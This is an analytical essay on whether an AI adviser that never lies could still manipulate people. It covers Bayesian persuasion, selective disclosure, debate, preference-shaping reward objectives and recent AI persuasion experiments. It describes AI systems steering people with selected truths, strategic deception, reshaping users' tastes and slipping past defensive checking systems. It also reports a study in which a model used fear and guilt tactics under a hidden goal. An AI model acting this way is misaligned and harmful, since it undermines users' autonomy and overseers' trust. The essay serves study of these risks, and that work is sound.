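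The harder case is a superintelligent adviser whose patient ends up with no false beliefs. Experiments suggest that AI systems already persuade people largely by giving them information, so forbidding a superintelligence to lie might leave it with most of its influence. Economists have modeled how far a speaker can steer a careful listener without lying, and their models help show what does and doesn't protect the listener.

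### A prosecutor who has to tell the truth

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 0.3. The judge considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if she comes to think the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

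Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor chose a perfect test, she would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. He gets the most convictions with a test that always flags the guilty and flags the innocent with probability 3/7. This test flags all 30 guilty defendants and 70 × 3/7 = 30 innocent ones, so a flagged defendant has a 30/60 = 0.5 chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only about 30 of them are guilty.

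She is right about 70 of the 100, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation makes her no more accurate. But it gets the prosecutor twice as many convictions as a perfect test would have.

He can't do better than this. If his test accused half of the innocent, an accused defendant would have only a 30/65 ≈ 0.46 chance of being guilty, and the judge would acquit everyone. More generally, if a judge reasons correctly, her estimates after the test average out to her estimate before it, here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit on the beliefs a speaker can produce in such a listener. A stricter judge is harder to exploit. If she convicted only when her estimate was at least 0.9, she would convict at most 0.3/0.9, or a third, of defendants,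 whatever test he chose.

It is hard to say that the prosecutor manipulates the judge, because he hides nothing from her and she is right that an accused defendant has an even chance of being guilty. On Klenk's account he may still be a manipulator, since he doesn't care whether his test shows her any reasons. The 30 innocent people she convicts have a more obvious complaint. Nobody misled them either, but they suffer because he arranged for nobody to find out that they were innocent.

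The model relies on strong assumptions. The prosecutor commits to a test before he knows its result, and can't hide or distort the result afterwards. The judge knows exactly how the test works. An adviser's patient has neither protection, because the adviser knows the facts before it chooses its words, and the patient doesn't know how it chooses them. Suppose the judge wrongly believed that the test implicated only 10 per cent of the innocent. She would then think that a defendant it implicated had a 30/37 ≈ 0.81 chance of being guilty. The prosecutor could use a test that implicated everybody, and she would convict all 100, at least until she noticed that it never cleared anyone. So her knowledge of his method is the main limit on him, and honest reports would limit him much less without it.

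*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a case in between. A central bank has committed to a report, but it publishes that report only with some probability and otherwise says whatever the country's leader wants. The firm that reads the report can't tell which has happened. Someone is in a similar position when they consult an adviser that is usually impartial but may not be this time.

### What silence reveals

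A wary listener can learn something from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose every used car has a certificate rating it from 1 to 10, and buyers know that sellers have these certificates. The seller of a 10 will show his. A car without a certificate on display is then a 9 at best, so the seller of a 9 will show his too, and so on down the scale. Only the seller of a 1 has nothing to gain by showing his certificate, so buyers can infer that a car without one on display is a 1.

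In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a general result of this kind. In his model, a salesman can withhold facts or be vague about them but can't misreport them. If he says a product "meets or exceeds" some standard, the buyer assumes it barely meets it. With a buyer this suspicious, the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. So if a patient knew that the adviser wanted him to have an operation and that it knew the death rate, he could conclude from its silence about the rate that the rate was bad.

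But Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect concealment, as if he could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why company managers often withhold information, and allowed for the possibility that a manager has none. Suppose that half of all cars are good and that half of all sellers have had an inspection. Out of 100 sellers, 25 have a good report and show it, 25 have a bad one and hide it, and 50 have no report. The 75 silent sellers include 25 with good cars, so a buyer should think that a silent seller's car has a one in three chance of being good, even if the seller is hiding a bad report.

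With a superintelligence, the listener is much worse off, because he may not even know what kinds of things it could know. No patient would be suspicious if it failed to mention a drug interaction that nobody else had discovered. The listener may also not know what the superintelligence wants. Milgrom's buyer can treat silence as bad news only because he knows that the salesman wants to sell.

A person can also take in only so much information. When Milgrom's buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose an adviser knows 1,000 facts about an operation that is a bad idea, and only ten of them strongly favour it. Those ten are enough to fill a conversation. Even an adviser trying to help the patient would have to leave out nearly everything, so the patient can't safely assume that the omitted facts were unfavourable.

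The patient would do better to ask questions. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues for guarding against subtle deception by a truthful AI. People could ask it, for example, whether a day of their own research would greatly change their minds. An adviser that never lies and predicts people well has to answer such a question or avoid it. Milgrom's reasoning works again here, because the patient knows that the adviser could answer and can therefore treat evasion as a warning. Tarsney replies that the adviser might gain so much trust that people don't think to ask, or might find a true but misleading answer. The proposal also requires the adviser to be truthful about its own predictions, which is harder to check than whether it quoted a survival rate correctly.

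### When the speaker can predict every reaction

If a superintelligence could foresee a patient's reaction to every possible answer, it would be choosing what he ended up believing, whichever answer it gave. Saying nothing would also be a choice, because it would know what he would do then too. It might therefore seem that all of its answers would manipulate him, or that none would.

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, similarly argues that the better a system can model someone, the less coherent it is to ask whether the system is manipulating them. He thinks we ordinarily picture free will as a cause with no causes of its own. If Bob deceives a colleague about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and say he manipulated her. But all decisions have earlier causes, such as people's biology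 and surroundings. Byrnes expects increasingly capable AI systems to see people much as we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance, as things that respond predictably when pushed.

This argument leaves out the difference between foreseeing an effect and aiming at it. A doctor who tells a woman that her tumour is malignant knows that the news will frighten her. Her fear is a side effect if he tells her because she needs to know. But if he waits until just before she has to sign a consent form, because frightened people are more likely to sign, he is using her fear to get a signature. He can predict her reaction equally well in both cases. The subway passenger who pushed his rival out of the door also foresaw that he would bump into many people, but he aimed only at his rival.

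We can often tell informing from manipulating by asking what the speaker would have done if it had predicted a different response. Suppose an AI adviser gives a patient a plain answer and predicts that he will accept an operation. If it had instead predicted that he would understand the answer equally well but refuse, an adviser that chose the answer because it was accurate and relevant would still give it, while one that wanted him to accept would look for another. Testers could in principle check this by changing what a system predicts a simulated patient will decide and seeing whether its answer changes. Informing and manipulating therefore remain different even when the speaker can predict responses perfectly, though perfect prediction makes manipulation much easier.

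In reply, Byrnes considers designing an AI that gives people information without caring what they end up wanting. He agrees that this design fits our intuitions well, but he thinks an AI can't explain something new and surprising unless it cares whether people understand it. A good explainer notices where we are confused and plans how to change our minds, and what we believe affects what we want.

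That is a good objection to forbidding an AI to try to produce any belief, but a narrower rule might avoid it. A mathematics teacher tries to make her class believe a theorem, but she would stop if she found a mistake in the proof. An AI adviser could similarly try to give a patient an accurate picture of an operation without trying to bring about either decision. It would still have many equally accurate and clear answers to choose from, and would know which decision each would lead to. It could choose among them at random, or ask him what he wanted to hear about first. Choosing at random may seem a strange way to respect someone making an important decision, but at least it doesn't make his decision serve anyone else's aim.

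An adviser can still be at fault for a bad result it didn't aim at. If it foresees that a blunt but true answer will make the patient misunderstand his chances and refuse treatment he would have wanted, it ought to say more. Saying nothing further wouldn't be manipulation, but it would fail the patient, and a speaker that foresees more has more opportunities to fail people in this way.

### Comparing people with their better-informed selves

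We could look at where the adviser leads people instead of what it aims at. Byrnes considers comparing a person's conclusions with those she would reach after unlimited reflection in good circumstances. But he isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, since someone with infinite time to think might go mad.

Tarsney proposes a more modest comparison. A statement is manipulative, on his definition, if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. She is in these conditions if:

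1. someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to the choice, and
2. she has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is.

He defines deception in the same way, with beliefs in place of choices. He doesn't assume that people in these conditions reason well, because he wants conditions that real people could be put in, at least roughly, to see what they think. He also wants to avoid judging AI systems by what people ought to believe. A system that aimed at justified beliefs might, for instance, hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines to stop people from overreacting.

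Suppose a patient thinks that an operation has a 50 per cent chance of helping him, and would say 70 per cent after reading everything available. A statement is deceptive if it moves him further from 70 per cent, whether or not the statement is true. One that moves him to 95 per cent is deceptive, because it leaves him 25 points away instead of 20, but one that moves him to 60 per cent isn't.

The test gives fairly clear results for the adviser when the patient would have refused the operation without advice. An answer that leads him to accept isn't manipulative if he would endorse accepting under semi-ideal conditions, even if the adviser chose it from a thousand others for that effect. If he would endorse refusing, the same answer is manipulative, even if the adviser meant well. The test therefore doesn't account for the complaint of a patient who got the right treatment from an adviser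 that would have steered him just as readily towards the wrong one. However, that adviser would fail the test with other patients, so a tester who looked at enough of them would find the problem.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to definitions of deception based only on behaviour. He thinks that they include simple and less dangerous cases, and give researchers little help in deciding which internal mechanisms to look for. On his definition, a system strategically deceives someone only if it causes a false belief (or prevents a true one), believes the opposite, and acts as it does because it wants the person to have the false belief and expects its behaviour to produce it. Berger treats wanting and believing as just roles that internal states play in guiding behaviour, and is willing to attribute very simple versions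 of them to thermostats.

Tarsney would answer that a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous regardless of its internal workings. He also accepts that a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of situations, so the two approaches can work together. Berger's definition suits a researcher who can examine a system's internal workings, and Tarsney's suits a regulator who sees only what the system writes. Tarsney's definition of manipulation also covers an adviser that leaves patients with true beliefs, which Berger's does not.

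A more serious problem for Tarsney is what counts as available information. He means information that humanity as a whole can access, such as records on the public internet. But suppose the adviser discovers that the operation nearly always fails in people with a certain gene, and doesn't mention it. The patient could read every public record without learning this, so he would still endorse having the operation, and the adviser would pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor would also pass, because nobody ever ran the test that would have cleared the innocent. We could change the definition to include whatever the speaker knows, but we would then have to find out what a superintelligence knows.

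### Who could run the test

Human evaluators could run Tarsney's test on a small scale. They would compare what people believe or choose before and after hearing from an AI system, and what they endorse once they have studied the question properly. They would need many people and questions. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model would take thousands of hours of work, and companies can cheaply produce new variants, so he thinks testing them all this way would be hopeless.

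Tarsney therefore wants other AI systems to do most of the checking. Trainers would use a limited number of careful human investigations to teach a "defensive system" to recognise misleading statements and add the missing context. A regulator might run such a system, or a charity might offer it as a browser extension. He says that a legal requirement to use one would be desirable only with very strong assurances that its training was politically neutral, such as human feedback from a random sample of the population. He also wants the law or industry norms to require AI-generated text to come with the name of the model, the prompt and the full original output, so that the defensive system has more information to use.

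There is some evidence that AI systems can do this work. Tarsney cites a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which language models found flaws in summaries, including some that people had deliberately made misleading. Models have improved greatly since then, but so has their ability to write misleading summaries. A defensive system would eventually have to assess text by an author more capable than itself.

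Tarsney thinks honest persuaders could still have an advantage, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. One of his reasons is that liars have to keep their stories consistent, but this doesn't hinder the adviser, which tells no lies. His other reason is that if evidence would convince someone, showing it to her is usually enough, while misleading her takes more planning and may depend on her not coming across certain facts. This does apply to the adviser, but a superintelligence would be very good at planning. Tarsney also observes that Einstein couldn't persuade the world to abolish nuclear weapons, so great intelligence doesn't automatically make people persuasive. But the gap between Einstein and his listeners may be too small to tell us much about superintelligence, and Tarsney warns that a hostile system might need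 to succeed only once or twice.

### Rival speakers

An older safeguard against one-sided speakers, used in courts, is to let the other side speak too. In the prosecutor example, suppose a defence lawyer can order a perfect test for anyone the first test accuses. The judge would otherwise convict these defendants, so ordering the test can't hurt them. The second test clears the 30 who are innocent, and the judge now gets all 100 cases right.

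Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), examined when competition of this kind brings out all the relevant facts, assuming that listeners can verify whatever the speakers tell them. If the listener is well informed and suspicious enough, one speaker may be sufficient, much as in Milgrom's earlier model. If she is naive or badly informed, competition doesn't generally bring out all the facts, but it can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge and sophistication if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica later summarised one such condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some speaker wants it known.

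This is encouraging, since a patient will never be well informed compared with a superintelligence. But the condition can fail even between fierce competitors. Two companies that sell rival drugs for back pain will each reveal the side effects of the other's drug, but neither will mention that walking works just as well. Similarly, two AI advisers might disagree about everything else but agree that people should rely on AI advisers.

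Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 to train AI systems by making them debate. As Tarsney describes it, two similar systems argue over a set question, and training rewards each for convincing a human judge. The hope is that both will learn to argue for the true answer, because, as Irving and colleagues conjecture, it is harder to lie than to argue against a lie. The judge could then be much less capable than the debaters. She wouldn't need to work out the answer herself if one debater could point out a specific mistake by the other that she could check.

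The conjecture is about lies, so it doesn't directly cover debaters who state only truths. If one debater quotes a misleading survival rate, its opponent can supply the figure that corrects it. But suppose 990 of the 1,000 facts about an operation count against it and 10 count in its favour. If each debater has time for five facts, the judge hears five strong points on each side and may think the evidence is roughly balanced. The debater opposing the operation would have to convince her that hundreds more facts count against it, which she couldn't check during the debate. Training that rewards debaters for convincing judges may also make them better at exploiting judges' weaknesses.

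To test whether debate protects people from being steered with true statements, experimenters would have to forbid the debaters from saying anything false and give them information the judge lacks. They could then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with her accuracy after hearing a single adviser argue for a randomly chosen answer. They would also have to repeat the comparison with the same judge and increasingly strong debaters, because debate could work when the gap in ability is small but stop working as it grows.

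## Changing what people want

Experimenters can measure a judge's accuracy because their questions have right answers, but it is much harder to say whether someone has the right tastes. Suppose a woman used to spend her evenings with friends and, after a year with an AI companion, would rather talk to it. If it had lied to her, she would probably object when she found out. But she might learn exactly how it changed her tastes and still be glad, because she would be judging the change by her new tastes.

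She might sincerely approve of the change even if it was unacceptable, so asking her doesn't settle the question. Giving her all the relevant information and plenty of time, as in Tarsney's test, may not settle it either, because she could have thought just as carefully a year ago and reached the opposite view. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that designers who train only for satisfying the preferences people express can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

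Changing someone's tastes isn't always objectionable. A good music teacher does it for a living.

### A ten-period example

Suppose a user of the feed gets 1 unit of enjoyment from cooking videos in each period. If the feed leaves her tastes alone, she gets 10 units over ten periods. The feed could instead spend the first period getting her interested in celebrity feuds. She would enjoy nothing in that period, then get 3 units in each of the next nine, for a total of 27. Judged by her old tastes, the total would be 0, because the feuds are worthless by that standard. Suppose also that cooking videos would be worth 0 by her new tastes.

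| Tastes used to judge | Feed leaves her alone | Feed reshapes her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Her present tastes | 10 | 0 |
| The new tastes | 0 | 27 |
| Whatever tastes she has at the time | 10 | 27 |

The verdict depends on whose tastes count. More data about the user wouldn't settle it, because the example already assumes that we know exactly what she would enjoy. A feed that maximised her total enjoyment, counting what she enjoys at each moment, would change her tastes even if it planned only two periods ahead, since 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1.

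The bottom row also assumes that a unit of enjoyment is worth the same before and after the change. Perhaps fans of celebrity feuds just give everything higher scores. If each of her new units were worth a third of an old one, the 27 would shrink to 9, and the feed should not change what she wants.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which people facing such choices should take a weighted average of what their different selves want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss his proposal in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. If the new tastes get a weight of 30 per cent, reshaping scores 0.3 × 27 = 8.1 and leaving her alone scores 0.7 × 10 = 7. At 25 per cent the scores are 6.75 and 7.5, so leaving her alone scores higher. The example doesn't determine which weight is right. It also seems odd to give any weight to a self who will exist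 only if the feed creates her.

### Whether approval is enough

Harry Frankfurt's work suggests one reason to trust the user's later approval. In 1971 he pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette but want the craving not to move him. Fiona Whittingham, who criticises such accounts in a thesis at University College London, summarises Frankfurt's early view as holding that an action's autonomy depends on whether it conforms to the person's higher-order volitions. These are her desires about which desires should move her to act. The view is structural because it considers only how her attitudes fit together now, not how she came to have them.

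Frankfurt's account explains much of what people dislike about feeds. Someone who keeps scrolling at midnight while wishing she didn't want to is failing to govern herself in his sense. But the user in the ten-period example still governs herself in that sense if she loves celebrity feuds and is happy to be a person who loves them.

Alfred Mele invented a well-known case against views of this type. Beth is as gifted a philosopher as her colleague Ann, but she works less because she cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires psychologists, who work out what makes Ann so industrious. Then, without Beth's knowledge, they remove the values that compete with her work and give her Ann's. Beth is now devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, wholeheartedly endorses her devotion.

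On Frankfurt's view, Beth governs herself as well as Ann does, since their attitudes now have the same structure. Many people find this hard to believe. Mele defends the view that moral responsibility depends partly on how a person came to be as she is, which he calls historicism, or externalism. Ann had years to question her values and change them, whereas the psychologists bypassed Beth's ability to do so.

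A clumsy manipulator often leaves people with desires they would rather not have. A superintelligence might be able to instil a desire, make the person endorse it, and even convince her that this is a fine way to acquire desires. On the structural view, the more thoroughly it did this, the more autonomous she would be. Frankfurt accepted this consequence and held that a manipulator can give someone a new character that is truly hers. His defenders can add that the dean still wronged Beth as she was before, whatever we say about her life afterwards. This reply seems right, and it makes the structural view less alarming. But it also means that we can't judge whether the system should have changed someone by how autonomous she is afterwards.

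A different difficulty for historical views is that nobody chooses the origins of all her values. Parents, schools and languages shape people long before they can reflect, so anyone who holds a historical view has to say which histories are bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, John Christman holds that someone who acts on a desire is autonomous only if she wouldn't reject it after reflecting on how it arose. Beth might be furious if she learned about the dean, and would then fail this test. But she might pass it if the psychologists had been thorough enough to make her grateful for what they did.

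We could require that her reflection itself be free of interference. Gerald Dworkin called this "procedural independence", and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation among the things that prevent it. This requirement is plausible, but it makes it circular to define manipulation as influence that undermines autonomy, because we would need to know what manipulation is before we could say who is autonomous.

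The companion is harder to classify than the dean's psychologists, because it works through ordinary conversation over many months, as friends do. The woman who now prefers its company could have stopped to think on any evening. If the companion drew her away from her friends because users with fewer friends talk to it longer, the explanatory condition lets us object to how it changed her without deciding which of her two lives is better. We would still need to show that it bypassed her reason, since a chess club might also introduce people to chess because members pay fees, without manipulating them.

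### A model of changing rewards

Engineers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues' model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, a person has a different reward function for each "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change that state. Each reward function can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in another state. The model can therefore represent, for example, a sober man's opinion about whether anyone should serve him alcohol when he is drunk.

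In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally scores doing nothing at 10 per step and being shown the theories at −100, even if he later comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he scores being shown more at 100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each step, converting him totals −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps, less than the 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, converting him totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30, so the system converts him.

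Most of us would side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges now, but once she has exercised she will want them, even on days when she will be tired. The numbers are all the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would side with the later Diana. If both judgments are right, no formula that uses only these numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

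Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give a system. A third example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps show what is wrong with some of them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It rewards making people easier to please, so Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. |
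| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count at all, and converting Bob pays off in one step. |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in views he would have outgrown, or push Derek into a life he will hate. |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves he would have become without the system | It doesn't aim to improve on those selves, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. |
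| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no change allowed to how he would have developed | Often the system can only do nothing. |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | It still rewards clickbait, and the system can't plan. |
| Privileged reward | That of one outlook the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person's outlook. |
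| ParetoUD | That of every outlook he could come to have | Often the system can only do nothing. |

Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods resemble some of the worse options. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. These comparisons are somewhat idealised, and the examples are tiny. The examples prove that each objective can fail in some cases, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice or rule out a better objective.

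ParetoUD is the most interesting of the eight because it tries to permit good influence. Its central idea resembles a condition philosophers have proposed for nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew replies that manipulation could produce that judgement, and suggests asking whether she would approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter condition, unambiguous desirability, which requires the system to do at least as well as doing nothing by the standards of every outlook the person could reach. If several policies meet this condition, ParetoUD rules out any policy that is worse than another of them on some outlook and no better on the rest.

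A smoker who asks for help to quit, and is later glad that he did, meets Pettigrew's condition. He may not meet the stricter one if the system could also have talked him into loving cigarettes, because that version of him would object to the help. The more persuasive the system is, the more such objections there are. If a superintelligence could turn someone into almost anyone, then for nearly any help it gave him, it could instead have made him wish it had done nothing. We could ignore outlooks that he would reach only through manipulation, but then we would need some other way to identify manipulation.

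### Choosing a baseline

Several of these objectives compare the person with how he would have been otherwise, so they need a baseline. The simplest is his state when he started using the system. Carroll and colleagues (2023) object that people change even when nobody manipulates them, and that many changes are good, such as becoming better informed by reading the news. A boy who gets an AI tutor at twelve will want different things at sixteen whatever the tutor does, and we would worry if he didn't. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses the same problem for systems that learn from people's moral judgements, which also shift over time. Trainers should presumably follow shifts that come from more careful thought and might want to ignore others, so they have to find out what caused each shift.

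A second baseline is how the person would have developed without the system. This allows for the ways people's values change as they grow up, but natural development isn't always good. If a man is developing a gambling habit, a system that helped him stop would count as changing him, while one that let him continue would not. Byrnes discusses a stopgap by Max Harms that would penalise an AI for any difference it makes to people's values compared with doing nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the plan is worse than Harms admits, because learning facts can change what people want, though he later added that this criticism may be an overstatement.

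The meaning of "without the system" is also unclear. Carroll, Foote and colleagues report that researchers who study social media have compared feeds to chronological posts, to random recommendations and to having no platform at all. Suppose a user spends 40 per cent of her reading time on politics with the feed, 30 per cent with chronological posts, and 10 per cent with no platform. The feed's influence is then either 10 or 30 percentage points, and we can't tell from the data which figure to use.

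This gets worse as AI becomes more common. Suppose that a student's AI tutor, companion and news service all encourage the same ambition, and that any one of them would have been enough. Without the tutor, she would still have the ambition, so by this measure the tutor had no influence. The same is true of the other two, although together the three changed her. To see their joint effect we would have to remove all three, but in a world full of AI her parents and friends would have picked up the ambition from their own systems. Records of past behaviour may not help, because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, a system's recommendations can contaminate the data that later systems learn from.

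The most attractive baseline is the person's own view of how she should change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she asks for a burger a month later, her earlier instructions can guide the assistant. This baseline doesn't treat all change as harm, because people's views about their own desires can also show that they welcome a change. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such views only indirectly, and they suggest letting people score changes in their outlook directly.

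But people have no settled view about most of the ways they might change, and the views they do have can change too. An assistant whose goal was to get Alice to order more burgers could persuade her that she had been too hard on herself. That might even be true, in which case holding her to her old instructions would be a mistake. Before she first uses the system, she could write down how she hopes to change, and allow herself to revise the document only after a month without using the system. That would protect her from being persuaded in a single evening, but not from a change that took years, and it wouldn't help someone who had grown up with such systems and had never formed a view without them.

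## How persuasive AI systems are, and what that shows about stronger ones

Researchers have measured how far one conversation changes people's opinions, and in text, the best AI systems now change them more than human experts do. The argument that a superintelligence could get its way through people depends on it being able to predict how they would respond to what it told them. These experiments give some evidence on whether that is realistic, though nobody has measured what years of contact with an AI system do to people's values.

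### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of skilled human persuader. The team, from AISI and the University of Oxford, registered its plans in advance, ran four experiments and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

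The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online survey workers and 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 19 were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

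| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

Among participants who initially opposed their proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no good evidence that any of 275 individual human persuaders had beaten the AI's average.

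The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but they gained only about one point, which could easily be chance. They still trailed the AI in that experiment by 4.1 points.

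In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to the AI. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

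Most of this had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had discussed the charity received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

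### Why the AI won

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of about the debaters' length at about their speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and tied with the coached debaters, to within roughly 1.7 points either way.

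The number of claims also accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders, human and AI. It isn't clear why claims matter so much. Each one might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or a persuader who makes 37 claims may be more likely to include one that the listener cares about. If that is the reason, a system that could predict which claim would work wouldn't need to make the other 36.

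So the AI's lead is weak evidence that it understands its listeners better than an expert does. But the tie doesn't rule this out, because the AI was instructed to argue by giving information, which suits long replies. A system trained to persuade people in fifty words might have done better. A lead that comes from speed also still matters, because a superintelligent adviser would have no reason to write as slowly as a person.

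### What makes a system more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, examined which features of an AI system make it persuasive. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and used the same kind of rating before and after a conversation.

| Change to the system | Average gain |
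|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.50 points |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness, in open models | 2.32 points |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.63 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 points |
| Using information about the participant | 0.43 points |

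Post-training shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though OpenAI presumably didn't set out to make it better at arguing about British politics. The difference was larger than the gain the study estimated from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The third and fourth rows of the table come from a crude version of what the superintelligent adviser might do. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies. A separate system, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which would persuade the participant most, and the model sent that one. This made one small open model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their possible replies were too alike. The gains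 so far are modest, but a better predictor, with a thousand replies that really differed, might produce much larger ones.

Personalisation also had less effect than many people had feared. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine facts such as age and party, but no method increased persuasion by as much as one point. An AI companion learns far more than this in a year of nightly conversation, however, so the result is weak evidence of how much personalisation would help it persuade.

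Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. Across the study, an automated checker, which mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with all the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points and get nearly 30 per cent of its claims wrong.

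The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A rule against lying might therefore reduce an AI's influence only slightly. Listeners also seem to be poor judges of accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to think a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false.

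### Counting manipulative tactics

These studies measured all persuasion, including honest persuasion. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either chatted with the company's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided cards.

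The model always had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards a particular choice. In some conversations the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in others they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone but left the method up to it. They used another language model to check for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perceptions. They did this only for the conversations about public policy. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had the hidden goal but no such instructions.

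The 8.8 per cent figure suggests that a goal can be enough to produce some manipulation. But the model had a goal in every conversation, so the study can't show how many of the manipulative replies were due to the goal. The count also depends on defining manipulation by its tactics. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, all of the conversations were arguably manipulative, since the participants didn't know that the model was taking a side.

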